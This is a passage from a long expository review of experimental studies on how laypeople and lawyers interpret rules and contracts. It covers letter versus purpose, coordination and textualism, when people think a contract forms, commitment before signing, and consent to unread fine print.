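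In another of their studies, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs around, jumps and barks. The owner's stated aim is to spare customers a nuisance. Each volunteer judged whether four of eight possible offenders broke the rule. Almost everyone thought a badly behaved dog broke it, and 90% thought a quiet dog in a purse, easily mistaken for a toy, broke it too. Only 27% thought a robot dog did, although volunteers rated the robot nearly as annoying as the badly behaved dog. For a cat the figure was 23%, and for a goldfish it was 7%.

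Only 48% of volunteers thought the guide dog broke the rule, 42 percentage points fewer than for the quiet dog. Neither the rule's wording nor its stated purpose can explain this gap, because volunteers were equally sure that both were dogs and thought both bothered customers about equally little (2.5 and 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). Perhaps people assumed that the law lets guide dogs in anywhere, or perhaps they thought the owner couldn't have meant to exclude them, which would be a judgment about intent. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

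Stephen Garcia, Patricia Chen and Matthew Gordon had already reported in 2014 that both the letter and the spirit of a law affect how laypeople judge culpability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers have since found that both also influence children and people across several languages and cultures. This wider evidence is useful because Struchiner and colleagues studied mostly Brazilian volunteers recruited through social media. About half of those who judged the park rule had legal training, though the pattern was the same among them.

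### Quick and reflective answers

In both of those studies, volunteers had to say separately whether the act broke the rule's wording and whether it defeated its purpose. Those extra questions may have changed their answers to the main question. Struchiner and colleagues therefore wrote 24 borderline cases and asked 175 new volunteers one question about each case they saw. Some said whether the person broke the rule, some whether he did what its words describe, and some whether he deserved moral blame.

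In one scenario, Congress bans drivers from sending text messages after a young woman causes a fatal crash while typing a message. Felipe then dictates a message to his phone while driving and causes a crash that badly injures several people. On a scale from 1 to 7, volunteers rated him 4.2 on whether he had sent a text message while driving, 5.4 on blame, and only 3.1 on whether he had broken the law.

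Across the 24 cases, ratings of rule-breaking correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with how well the act fitted the rule's wording (0.55). Two cases both averaged 3.9 for rule-breaking, but for opposite reasons. In one, about eating in class, volunteers thought the act fitted the words (6.2) but was hardly blameworthy (1.8). In the other, about drinking and driving, they thought it fitted the words poorly (2.7) but was very blameworthy (6.7). Only about ten people answered each question about each case, so the ratings of single cases are rough.

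Purpose might have mattered more here because the cases were unclear, which would fit Hart's view, or because volunteers answered only one question. To find out, the researchers tested clear cases again with 364 new volunteers. Each volunteer judged either acts that only the wording forbade or acts that only the purpose forbade. Some also rated whether the person was morally to blame.

| | Only the wording forbids the act | Only the purpose forbids the act |
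|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Separate question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

The scores are average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the person broke the rule. Without the question about blame, volunteers gave similar scores to harmless acts that broke the wording and harmful acts that obeyed it, on average leaning slightly towards "no violation" for both. With the question, they agreed more that the harmless acts broke the rule, but their scores for the harmful acts hardly changed. A separate question about the wording made no detectable difference.

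Struchiner and colleagues call the answers given without the extra question spontaneous and the others more analytic. This is a narrow sense of "reflective", since the second group had no more time to think. Experiments with time limits test the effect of reflection more directly, with similar results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, purposes have more influence on people who must answer quickly.

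The effect of the blame question has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps people's idea of a rule includes both its words and its purpose, and the blame question leads them to set the purpose aside because they have already dealt with it. Or perhaps people think a rule is just its words, but are reluctant to say "he broke the rule" about someone who did nothing wrong, since it sounds like an accusation. Once they can say separately that he isn't to blame, they no longer need to deny that he broke the rule. Struchiner and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations.

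The difference matters to anyone who surveys people about a contract. If the second explanation is right, respondents who deny that a tenant with a quiet dog broke her lease may mean only that the landlord shouldn't evict her. A survey could separate the two by asking both questions. But it would then tend to get more literal answers to the first one, and a court would have to decide which version of the survey to believe. (Most volunteers in these last two studies had some legal training. The researchers found the same pattern when they allowed for that, but it is not an ideal sample for learning what laypeople think.)

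### Why a need to agree favors wording

Hannikainen and a large team repeated this kind of test in 15 countries (*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, 2022). People mostly relied on the letter of a rule over its spirit, but how much they did so varied markedly between countries, depending on how far they let their moral view of an act affect their judgment of whether it broke the rule. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were more inclined to leave their moral view out altogether.

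The team also tested whether the need to coordinate could help explain textualism. In a two-player game, participants had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with, and this made them stick more closely to a rule's literal meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a later study by Bystranowski, Hannikainen and Tobia (2025) as finding that paying laypeople to coordinate makes them more textualist.

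An example with invented numbers shows why. Two strangers must each decide whether Fuller's memorial truck breaks the park rule, and they win a prize if their answers match. Suppose 95% of people think a truck is a vehicle, while 60% think the park ought to allow the memorial. The players have about a 90% chance of matching if both go by the wording (0.95² + 0.05²), but only a 52% chance, barely better than tossing coins, if both go by what they think ought to happen (0.6² + 0.4²).

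Each player has reason to use the wording if they expect the other to, even if neither thinks it gives the better result. Game theorists call this kind of answer a focal point, because it stands out enough for people to converge on it without talking. But if one player knows that the other will follow her conscience, his best answer is "allowed", which matches hers 60% of the time whatever the sign says.

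Philosophers of law have long defended literal rules on similar grounds. People with different moral views can seldom agree on what a rule should achieve, but they can agree on a text and predict what it requires of them. Struchiner and colleagues quote Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who argue that even people who were "angels but not gods" would need determinate rules, because they would all want to do right but would disagree about what that was.

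The coordination argument depends on the wording being clear. For example, laypeople were split over whether bacteria in sandblasting sand were "pollution", and two of them chosen at random would have given the same answer only about 39% of the time. A word like that is a poor focal point, and an obvious shared purpose might be a better one. So if people favor wording because it helps them coordinate, they have little reason to favor it in disputes where courts find a term ambiguous.

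The game shows that a need to coordinate can push people toward textualism, but not that this is why lawyers become textualists. Law schools may teach the habit. Struchiner and colleagues also suggest that an official who answers to a higher authority can defend a literal reading more easily than her own view of what a rule is for. All three explanations could be true at once.

### Where people find a rule's purpose

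A rule's purpose might be the goal its maker originally had, the goal that best justifies it morally, or the goal people now use it to achieve. Almeida and colleagues tested which of these goals people choose.

In one of the stories, Lord Bacon owns a large estate that his poor neighbors often cross on foot. He finds land mines left over from the war and successfully keeps the neighbors from being hurt by introducing a heavy fine for trespassing. Over the years he comes to despise poor people, and he tells his friends that he now cares only about keeping everyone but nobles off his land. The fine also achieves this goal. Some participants read a version in which he built a wall instead of introducing a fine. In other versions of the stories, the bad goal came first and the good one later.

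The 145 American participants rated how much they agreed with each statement of the purpose. They strongly favored the current goal over the original one, and it made no detectable difference whether the current goal was good or bad. They also treated the rule and the wall alike. The results were similar when the researchers gave the stories about rules to 150 Brazilian lawyers and law students.

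But Lord Bacon both made the rule and changed its use, so the story contrasts what he wanted then with what he wants now, rather than a maker's intent with other people's practice. Earlier experiments on physical objects suggest that this difference matters, because participants thought an established shared practice changed an object's purpose but one person's new use didn't. In one experiment, an inventor makes a "tog" for catching bugs and a later owner uses it to collect raindrops; participants said it was for catching bugs. In another, a whole community stops using some metal tubes as drinking straws and agrees to use them as wind chimes; participants said the tubes were for making sounds.

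Original intentions counted for more when there was no settled practice. In a further study, American laypeople read about a city council that voted unanimously to clear houses from the hillsides. Thirty of its 50 members wanted to raise land prices downtown, and 20 wanted to protect poor residents from landslides. Some participants read a version with the numbers reversed. Participants were more willing to call a goal the law's purpose if the majority had wanted it, again regardless of whether the goal was good. On average, though, they agreed that each goal was a purpose of the law, so they apparently think that a rule can have more than one.

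Brazilian lawyers answered differently from American laypeople. Almeida and colleagues found that the 101 lawyers in this version also favored the majority's goal, but preferred good goals to bad ones. They tended to accept a goal that only a minority had wanted if it was good, and to reject it if it was bad. The researchers suggest that lawyers have a special legal concept of purpose. The difference could also be between Brazilians and Americans, since all the lawyers were Brazilian and all the laypeople were American.

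This seems to conflict with the finding that lawyers disregard morality more than laypeople do, but participants in the two studies were answering different questions. Hannikainen's participants decided whether someone had broken a rule, and the lawyers tended to set their moral views aside. Almeida and colleagues told participants that courts and scholars were trying to establish the law's purpose. A lawyer may think that purpose should seldom override wording, but that a court should choose a respectable purpose when it does need one.

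### Whether lawyers read more literally

Giving weight to the wording is different from reading it literally, so lawyers who lean towards the wording may not read more literally. Ordinary speakers leave a good deal unsaid and rely on listeners to fill it in. If Mario tells Luigi to use a wrench in taking apart a hydraulic machine, he means that Luigi should use it as a tool, though Luigi would satisfy the literal words by using it to prop open the door while he worked. A reader who rejects that literal interpretation is working out what the words communicate, not looking past them to some further goal.

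In *When Lawyers Are More Logical Than Ordinary Speakers*, Domaneschi, Poggi and Marocchini (2022) tested whether lawyers accept such implied meanings less readily. They recruited 243 native Italian speakers, 137 with a master's degree in law and 106 with a degree in another subject. Participants read 12 sentences presented as everyday remarks, including Mario's, and 12 presented as parts of statutes. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated how much they agreed with one randomly chosen interpretation of each sentence. One statute punished "anyone who uses a firearm in a violent crime". Its interpretation was either that the person commits the crime by using the firearm or that he uses the firearm in no specific way during the crime.

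| Type of sentence | Interpretation | Law graduates | Other graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Implied | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| Statute | Literal | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| Everyday remark | Implied | 3.73 | 4.08 |
| Everyday remark | Literal | 3.73 | 3.74 |

Both groups preferred the implied meaning of statutes, and the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. But law graduates were less willing than the others to accept the implied meaning of everyday remarks. The researchers hadn't expected this and had no good explanation.

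The evidence for the surprising result is weaker than it looks. The statistical tests treated every rating as independent, but each person gave 24 of them, and someone who gives few high ratings tends to do so throughout. The tests therefore understate the uncertainty. The experiment also found no difference with statutes, but this doesn't establish that there is none. The law group was mixed and included 90 practicing attorneys but only one judge. The researchers call the experiment a pilot and note that Italian rules of interpretation may have affected the answers.

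Even so, "textualism" can run together the questions of how to read a rule's wording and whether the rule's purpose can override it. A lawyer may refuse to let purpose override the wording and still read the wording as an ordinary speaker would. In the phone dispute, a customer who says that "unlimited data" implies a usable connection is making a claim about what the words communicate. She would have a harder time arguing that her contract entitles her to a fast connection because its purpose is to keep people in touch. On this evidence, a lawyer might be quite open to the first argument but resist the second.

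The graduates without legal training treated statutes and everyday remarks much alike. This is compatible with the earlier finding that laypeople take terms in laws to have technical legal meanings, because someone can think that "firearm" has a statutory definition and still assume that "uses a firearm" means using it as a weapon.

### What contracting parties want

All of these participants judged other people's rules and had nothing to gain from the answer, unlike people in a contract dispute. Ubertone, in *Can Legal Interpretation Be a Coordination Game?*, imagines two neighbors with a tall, sick tree between their properties. If nobody pays for its care, it may fall and damage both. The neighbors have a contract that covers this kind of problem, and each reads it as requiring the other to pay.

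These two both want to save the tree, but one can win on the meaning of the contract only if the other loses, so they aren't trying to match each other's answers. Bruno Celano, a legal philosopher whose argument Ubertone examines in another article, calls this a "struggle-for-the-text game". He contrasts it with ordinary conversation, where speakers and listeners both gain from understanding words in the same way. Ubertone adds that the parties also fight over the facts, disputing what documents and witnesses show.

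To decide how a court should read a contract, it makes more sense to ask what the parties would have wanted when they signed, before either knew which method would help them, than to ask what they want during a dispute. By then, the party favored by the wording will want a judge who reads it strictly, and the other will want one who hears testimony about what they told each other.

At that stage, if both neighbors can predict how a court will read a clause, they know what they have to do, and if they disagree they can settle without paying for a trial. That is a reason to want a strict reading. But strict readings also enforce drafting mistakes. A court that looks only at the wording can't discover that both neighbors used "the tree" to mean the oak and that the clause accidentally describes the elm.

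How those costs compare depends on the deal. A bank that makes thousands of similar loans can tolerate some wrong decisions because they will roughly cancel out, and it saves money on every dispute that a court resolves quickly. Someone who later buys one of those loans never heard the negotiations and has only the document to go by. The neighbors have one tree and probably wrote their agreement without a lawyer, so they have more to fear from a badly chosen word. They were also both there when they made the agreement, and might well want a court to hear how they made it. A single answer to what "contracting parties" want is unlikely to suit both the bank and the neighbors.

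Commercial contracts often include an integration clause, which declares that the document is the parties' whole agreement. Parties can also choose the law of a state, such as New York, whose courts interpret contracts strictly. These choices suggest that many businesses want courts to pay less attention to negotiations.

These clauses are imperfect clues, however. Lawyers copy clauses from old contracts without much thought, and the stronger side may have insisted on a clause that the weaker side disliked. A company may choose New York law because its lawyers know it. An integration clause only keeps earlier promises from adding to the deal, and parties who want that might still want a judge to read the remaining words in light of the deal's purpose.

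### From rules to two-party agreements

The finding that wording counts for more than purpose, but that both count, most plausibly carries over to standard-form contracts. A company writes a standard form alone and applies it to everyone, much as the restaurant owner applies the ban on dogs. The "no dogs" clause in a lease is almost the same rule, except that the tenant signs it. Signing might make tenants take the wording more seriously than diners do, but none of these experiments tested that.

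The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to contracts. The rules in the experiments mostly had purposes that nobody would oppose, such as safety or a clean floor, while many contract terms exist to protect one side's profits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, morally good purposes affect judgments of rule-breaking much more than bad ones do. Protecting profits isn't bad, but people may still be less willing to extend a cancellation fee than a safety rule to a case its wording doesn't cover. They might also be more willing to excuse a customer who violates the wording without causing harm.

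The findings about purpose apply only partly to contracts. Suppose an office orders lunch "by noon", and for a year both the office and the caterer treat one o'clock as good enough. Their conduct resembles that of the community that turned straws into wind chimes. Laypeople would probably use it to judge what the term is for, and courts also give weight to how both parties have performed a contract. If the caterer alone starts arriving at one, the case is more like that of the single owner of the tog. Lord Bacon's story fits neither case well, because he never needed anyone's consent to change the use of his own rule.

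The council vote has no real counterpart in a contract. When 30 members want one thing and 20 want another, the majority is an obvious tiebreaker, but there is no majority when a buyer and a seller meant different things. A court has to ask another question to choose between them, such as which of them had reason to know what the other meant, and none of the experiments on rules measured how laypeople answer it.

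The experiments also provide little evidence about parties who share an understanding that their document fails to express. Someone who lets the wording of a park rule override its purpose is choosing a public text over a goal that other people may not share. If two parties both meant the oak but wrote "elm", they do share a goal, and following the wording would defeat it. Their situation is closer to the mother's note about the autobahn than to the park rule, and people might weigh intent much more heavily there. When only one party relied on something outside the document, as when a buyer trusts a seller's promise that the fine print contradicts, the other party may want the wording enforced, and a preference for text over purpose isn't enough to predict whose side laypeople will take.

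## What people think makes an agreement binding

Parties sometimes disagree about whether they have a contract at all, not just about its wording or purpose. In a Missouri case from 1907, an employee named Embry asked his boss, McKittrick, about his job for the following year. McKittrick answered, "Go ahead, you're all right." Embry took this as a yes. McKittrick said he had never meant to commit himself, but the court found a contract.

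Under the objective theory of contract, a contract exists once each side has outwardly shown that it agrees, usually because one made an offer and the other communicated its acceptance. For example, in 1954 a Virginia court made a landowner named Zehmer sell land to his neighbor Lucy, although Zehmer insisted that he had been drunk or joking. But Lucy would have lost if he hadn't thought the deal was real, as Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) point out in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*. American law requires a signed document for some contracts, including sales of expensive goods, but for many others spoken words are enough.

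### Where people think a contract begins

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman gave 100 people on Mechanical Turk four stories and asked at what point in each a contract would first exist under American law. Respondents earned a dollar, plus 25 cents for every correct answer.

In the first story, Pam posts on Facebook that she hopes to get $2,000 for her old Toyota. Doug emails, "I'll buy it!" and offers to bring a check the next day. Pam replies yes, and he pays and takes the car. Lawyers would usually call Pam's post an advertisement, Doug's email an offer, and Pam's reply the acceptance that made the contract. *Intuitive Formalism in Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2015), citing a manuscript of the study, reports that 51% of respondents chose the payment as the moment the contract formed, 24% chose Pam's reply and 18% chose Doug's email, even though the story told them that people could form contracts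 by email. Doug's email is a defensible answer, since a court might treat Pam's post as an offer, but only 42% chose either email.

In the second story, Tim, a contractor, gives a homeowner a written offer to build an addition for $11,000 and asks her to call his office to accept. That night she tells a friend that she has decided on Tim, then signs the paperwork alone. She phones him in the morning. The call forms the contract, because until then Tim has heard nothing. A third of respondents said the contract was formed by the call, but most chose the signature, which nobody had seen. Very few chose the conversation with the friend, so respondents weren't simply looking for the moment she made up her mind.

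In the third story, a homeowner signs a contractor's form at home and mails it the next day. Under the "mailbox rule", acceptance takes effect when she mails the form. More than half of respondents again chose the signature, according to Wilkinson-Ryan, and mailing the form was barely more popular than the moment she took it home to think it over. In the last story, a customer orders speakers by phone, pays by card, and finds further terms in the box eight days later. Respondents favored the moment of payment, but courts and scholars disagree about when that contract begins, so everyone got the bonus.

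People usually sign in front of the other party or hand the form over immediately, so "a contract starts when you sign" works as a rule of thumb. The researchers wrote stories in which signing and telling the other side did not happen together, and many respondents still thought the contract started at signing.

Their answers are an example of lay formalism, the belief that signed paperwork settles what is owed, whatever was said or understood. Wilkinson-Ryan, who calls it "intuitive formalism", thinks people learn it as consumers. Most of their contracts are with companies like Amazon or Visa, which always record a signature or a click, and courts almost always enforce the result. (The same outlook may affect how people treat unread terms and what they expect a judge to order.)

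This belief is understandable, because someone with no document may struggle to prove that a deal existed. But emails are good evidence too, and most respondents still didn't think Pam and Doug had made a contract by email. Wilkinson-Ryan adds that people can overlook formalities the law does require. One is consideration, which means that each side must give or promise something in exchange, though her evidence that this requirement surprises people is only anecdotal.

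### Whether a contract makes people less willing to leave

Another of Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman's studies tested whether believing that a contract exists changes what people would do. They asked 296 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine buying car insurance from a local agent for $77 a month. In one version, the customer had a one-year contract that she could cancel for free within three days. In the other, she was insured right away and could cancel for free during the first three days, but her one-year contract would start only after that. Her practical position was the same in both versions.

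A rival insurer then advertised discounts. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with a contract rated their likelihood of calling for a quote at 4.2, compared with 5.1 for people without one. When the rival offered to save them $7 a month, the two groups rated their likelihood of switching at 3.9 and 4.5, respectively. Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan had earlier found the same pattern among law students who imagined leasing a car.

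However, the contract version of the insurance story also ends with "You sign and drive home", while the other version ends with "You agree and drive home". Some of the effect may therefore come from the act of signing and not from the contract's existence.

Wilkinson-Ryan tested signing more directly. Her participants imagined selling a motorboat to a buyer from Craigslist for $12,000. The state imposed a three-day waiting period, during which either side could cancel without penalty. Some participants read that they and the buyer had signed an agreement of sale, while others read that they had only agreed aloud. When a passerby then offered $12,500, 30.3% of those who had signed would cancel the first sale, compared with 44.0% of those who hadn't. The median price at which participants would cancel was $13,500 with a signature and $13,000 without. The gap in cancellations is only just statistically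 significant (p = 0.047), and Wilkinson-Ryan doesn't describe who the participants were.

The signature had no detectable effect on how wrong people thought it would be to cancel. They rated it 4.1 out of 7 with a signature and 3.9 without.

Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan report in *The Psychology of Contract Precautions* (2013) that people also protect themselves less once they have a contract. They asked 410 people to imagine hiring movers and then learning that an old piano was worth almost $4,000, not the $1,000 they had assumed. Of those still negotiating with the movers, 79% said they would probably ask for a clause setting the compensation for damage, compared with 67% of those who had already signed.

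To rule out awkwardness about reopening a signed contract as the explanation, the researchers had participants imagine buying a used car on eBay and offered them a warranty from eBay itself, which didn't involve the seller. Participants would pay an average of $196 for it before completing the purchase and $176 afterwards. They may still have assumed that they would only have completed a purchase from a seller they trusted.

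### Phone calls, screens and age

In *From Promise to Form*, Hoffman (2016) asked whether a lifetime of clicking "I agree" gives younger people a different idea of contracts. He surveyed 1,008 American adults aged 18 to 90, a sample meant to resemble the national population.

In one experiment, participants read about Sally, who buys a cellphone either on a website or from a salesman over the phone. In both versions, she could look up further terms but doesn't. One of those terms allows returns only within ten days. The cellphone arrives while she is on vacation. She dislikes the color and sends it back, but misses the deadline, and the company bills her $20. Of the people who read about the website, 6% denied that she had a binding contract, compared with 14% of those who read about the phone call. The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether she had behaved morally.

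The difference between the website and phone contracts was larger among younger people. Of those aged 35 or under, 3% said the website contract was not binding and 16% said the same of the phone contract. Among older people, the figures were 7% and 12%. Hoffman suspects that online shopping has made spoken agreements seem less legitimate. In his statistical estimates for the younger group, 21% of very frequent online shoppers rejected the phone contract, compared with 10% of those who never shopped online. This correlation does not establish that online shopping caused the difference, and a single survey cannot show whether today's young adults will keep these views as they age.

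A website differs from a phone call in being both written and digital, so Hoffman also compared paper with a screen. In this scenario, Kevin signs a pharmacy's form for mail-order medicine, either on paper or on a tablet, and overlooks a box he should have checked to keep his details from marketing companies. People were about equally likely to think he had agreed to the sharing whether he signed on paper or on a tablet. Among those over 35, 55% thought the sharing was unfair when he signed on a tablet and 48% when he signed on paper. Among younger people, 49% thought it was unfair in both cases. Hoffman concludes that a paper signature made the sharing seem fairer, but the overall effect is weak. By his figures, a difference at least that large in favor of paper would arise by chance about one time in nine.

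Few people denied that Sally's online purchase was binding, which counts against Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman's guess that clicking a button wouldn't feel like a commitment in the way that signing does. People seem to distinguish more sharply between writing and speech than between paper and screens.

Younger people also expected the law to be harsher. Hoffman adapted a real case in which a mother bought household goods on credit. When she fell behind after buying a television, the store tried to take back things she had bought earlier. On a scale from 1 to 6, people aged 18 to 25 rated this 3.54 for legal appropriateness, and people over 75 rated it 2.74. Hoffman then explained that courts can refuse to enforce a very one-sided contract if the weaker party had no meaningful choice. After that, 24% of the youngest group firmly thought the contract was enforceable, compared with 43% to 49% in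 the age groups above 55. He infers that young adults see contract law as a game with strict rules, and become more sympathetic to the loser once they learn that the rules take unfairness into account.

The word "contract" affected older people's choices more than younger people's. Hoffman offered a gym membership at $50 a month for a full year, or $60 a month with the right to leave at any time. Among people over 35, 74% chose the flexible option when he labeled it "no contract", and 61% chose it when he labeled it "cancel at any time". The label made almost no difference to younger people.

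### Commitment before any paperwork

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman tested whether people think an agreement binds them only once they sign, in which case they should feel free to walk away until then. Just under 300 people imagined shopping for a used Mazda at a dealer that gave full refunds within three days of signing. Each person read about one stage of the purchase, then learned that another dealer had almost the same car for $250 less.

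| Stage reached with the first dealer | Would or might switch | How wrong not to buy from the first dealer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Left a voicemail asking about the car | 88.3% | 1.5 |
| Emailed an offer of $15,000 | 80.8% | 2.0 |
| Dealer accepted the offer by phone | 60.8% | 2.1 |
| Signed the contract and paid | 42.8% | 2.9 |

People's willingness to leave the deal fell most when the dealer accepted. Under the legal test, that is when a contract forms, though most respondents missed this in the story about Pam and Doug. Willingness to leave therefore followed offer and acceptance more closely than beliefs about the law did. It fell again when the buyer signed and paid, but the story combines those two steps, and the drop may partly reflect that getting a refund is more trouble than sending an email.

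"Psychological contract" is a useful term for this sense of commitment. Denise Rousseau, who studies organizations, defines it as a person's belief that someone has made a promise in return for something, and that each side now owes the other. Rousseau was writing about employment, but Wilkinson-Ryan (2012), in *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract*, applies the idea to contract law. Wilkinson-Ryan describes a legal contract as a promise that the legal system recognizes, and a psychological contract as one that the parties themselves recognize. Because the term describes what one person believes, the Mazda buyer may have a psychological contract with the dealer before signing anything, even if the dealer sees things differently.

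People can feel obliged even without a promise if the other side has done something for them. In Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman's final study, 101 people imagined telling the owner of an old Camry that they would pay his asking price of $2,300 if the car was clean and drove well. They arranged to see it the following weekend. In one version, the owner then took down his "For Sale" sign and had the car professionally cleaned. In the other, he had it cleaned before he advertised it.

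Before the visit, a used car lot offered a similar car for $2,000. If the owner had gone to this trouble for them, 70.0% of people would switch, compared with 84.3% if he hadn't. That gap could be chance (p = 0.089), but the effect was clearer in the prices people named. The median saving they required to switch was $200 if the owner had gone to the trouble and $100 if he hadn't.

Business practice also suggests that people rely on agreements without waiting for paperwork. For a study published in 1963, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers and found that businessmen often preferred to rely on a handshake or "a man's word", even when taking serious risks. They had a practical reason as well as a moral one, since someone who broke his word might lose future business.

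### When real money is at stake

The experiments described so far asked people to imagine a deal. Respondents could earn a bonus for identifying when a contract began, but they had no agreement of their own to keep or break. In Hoffman and Eigen's *Contract Consideration and Behavior* (2017), participants had a real agreement and could make money by breaking it.

Contracts often contain a recital of consideration, a sentence stating that each side has received something in exchange. Lon Fuller wrote in 1941 that legal formalities like this make people think before they commit. Temple Law School's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment*, a summary of an early draft, describes how Hoffman and Eigen tested the idea. They paid 2,000 people online to divide a sum of money between two other people. Some participants' agreements included a recital, and some included both a recital and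 a real extra payment of between 25 cents and a dollar. Others stated that no contract existed, and a control group's agreements didn't mention contracts. Everyone then got a chance to back out and take some of the money for themselves, with no legal penalty.

Most people kept their word. The recital alone made no significant difference. The extra payment made people less likely to back out, and so did the statement that they were not making a contract.

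These results cast doubt on the idea that legal formality makes people feel committed. Legal wording had no effect, and people who read that they had no contract were more faithful to the agreement. The extra payment may have worked as a small favor that people wanted to return, like the cleaning of the Camry. However, Hoffman and Eigen tested sentences, which people can skim, while the boat study tested a signature, which requires them to do something. Backing out also meant taking money from two strangers, so the experiment measured generosity as well as respect for promises.

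Age mattered here too. According to Temple Law School, 54% of participants aged 18 to 24 backed out, compared with 22% of those aged 55 to 64. Hoffman reports that 51% of men and 31% of women backed out. He cautions that the experiment included relatively few older people and that only some of the age differences were statistically significant.

In an earlier experiment with a real online task, Eigen found that people were more likely to do what they had agreed to if they had even a trivial say in the terms. Appeals to morality also worked better than legal language.

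Economists have studied reciprocity with real money in the trust game. One player can send some of her money to a stranger, and the experimenter triples it. The stranger decides how much to return and is free to keep it all. In the original experiment, 30 of 32 people sent something. Wilkinson-Ryan cites counts of 11 of 28 strangers in one version and 13 of 24 in another who returned enough for the sender to profit, though she describes this as most strangers.

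### Legal duty and moral duty

People can believe that a contract begins with a signature and still feel committed before they sign, because legal and moral duty are separate questions. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman tentatively conclude that people judge their legal duty mainly by formality, but that in judging their moral duty they also consider what they promised and what the other side has done in return. Someone may think Doug was legally free to drop out after his emails with Pam, yet think badly of him if he did. Sally's case fits this account, since a written agreement made people more likely to see a binding contract but didn't change their moral view of her.

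The boat study fits less well. All the sellers knew they could cancel without penalty, but those who had signed were less willing to cancel than those who hadn't, even though they didn't rate canceling as more wrong. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that a signature may lead the buyer to count on the sale and be more disappointed if it falls through, or that the act of signing may have a meaning of its own. If sellers who had signed were more worried about disappointing the buyer, they would probably have rated canceling as more wrong, though a single question could easily miss a small difference.

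Because people often keep informal promises, many of their mistakes about the law do no harm. A buyer who wrongly thinks that an email doesn't bind her will probably still pay. The mistake can hurt her if she withdraws to take a better offer, thinking that she is still negotiating. Companies can also take advantage of the weight people give to signatures. If a store gets a signature early and promises easy returns, customers may stop comparing prices. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman think the same tendency weakens laws that give buyers a few days to cancel, because those laws assume that people reconsider a purchase as freely after signing as before.

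## Whether people feel bound by terms they did not read

People who think a signature makes a contract usually sign contracts without reading them. The best evidence comes from records of online shopping, because people tend to describe their own habits too favorably. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen used browsing records to count how often shoppers opened a seller's terms. *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan 2014) cites an early version of their study, in which shoppers did so on 55 of 120,545 visits to online stores, or about one in 2,200. Those who looked spent a median of 29 seconds on an agreement several pages long. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin 2019) cites the version published in 2014, in which one or two of every thousand buyers of retail software looked at the license before buying.

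In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2012) used software shoppers' browsing records and found that making contract terms easier to access produced no meaningful rise in reading. The few shoppers who did read the contract didn't respond to its terms.

People expect to read more of a contract than they think others would. Wilkinson-Ryan asked 120 members of an online panel to imagine getting a new credit card with a three-page contract. On average, they expected to spend 10.6 minutes on it and to read 65% of it closely enough to get the gist. They thought the average consumer would spend 6.1 minutes and read 33%. Still, many people admit that they don't read online contracts. In one survey, 89% of undergraduates at the University of Georgia called themselves non-readers of click-through agreements, and in another, only about 4% of law students claimed to read standard online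 contracts.

There is less evidence about whether people read paper contracts. Leases may be one kind that people do read, since 57% of tenants in a 1970 study said they had read theirs thoroughly before renting. This figure is also self-reported, but reading a lease is more worthwhile because it commits the tenant to a large expense for a year or more.

For most contracts, skipping the terms makes sense. Current Affairs' *We Must End "Rule By Contract"* (2019) gives an estimate of 201 hours a year, or 33 minutes a day, for a person to review the privacy policies of the online services she uses. The purchase is usually small, most terms are harmless, and a bad one will probably never affect the buyer. Difficult wording may matter less than critics of fine print have long assumed. Hoffman's *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* discusses research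 suggesting that consumer contracts aren't especially hard to read.

*Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance* reports an online experiment in which people spent almost three times as long on a form contract when they got less information about the deal outside it. People who skip the terms can still often guess what is in them. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) asked Facebook users what they expected the site's user agreement to contain. The users were right about many provisions, but a few unfavorable ones surprised them.

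### Who is to blame for an unread fee

In the first of five experiments in her 2014 article, Wilkinson-Ryan tested whether people excuse a customer for not reading a long contract. She paid 100 people on Mechanical Turk to read about Kevin, who gets a credit card and a contract in the mail and activates the card without reading the contract. A month later he discovers a $5 fee for paying his bill online, which is how he had planned to pay. The contract was two pages in one version of the story and 15 in the other. Everyone read both versions, but the percentages below come from the one each person read first.

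| Statement | Agreed, 2-page contract | Agreed, 15-page contract |
|---|---|---|
| It is reasonable to expect Kevin to read the contract | 76% | 34% |
| Kevin consented to the fee | 86% | 82% |
| Companies should explain fees in some other way | 92% | 96% |
| Hidden fees like this should be banned | 82% | 88% |

Most people thought it unreasonable to expect Kevin to read a 15-page contract, but nearly all of them still thought he had consented to its terms. They blamed him about as much as if the contract had been short (5.28 out of 7, compared with 5.48), yet most wanted to ban the fee.

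With about 50 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 10 or even 15 percentage points in consent. Length probably does have some effect. People who saw both versions blamed Kevin 0.78 points less for skipping the longer contract and rated his consent 0.42 points lower. Their rating of whether he could reasonably have read it fell by much more, 2.31 points. (In the experiment about the strawberry farmer's flood, by contrast, seeing both versions made a difference disappear.) So length matters when people notice it, but many who saw both versions blamed Kevin just as much for skipping the longer one, even though they thought nobody should have to read it.

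These views are compatible. A driver can think that a parking sign is absurdly long and still think she should pay the ticket. Wilkinson-Ryan accepts that some participants may hold a similarly strict view, that anyone who enters a deal takes the risk of what is in it. The duty to read also places that risk on the person who enters the deal.

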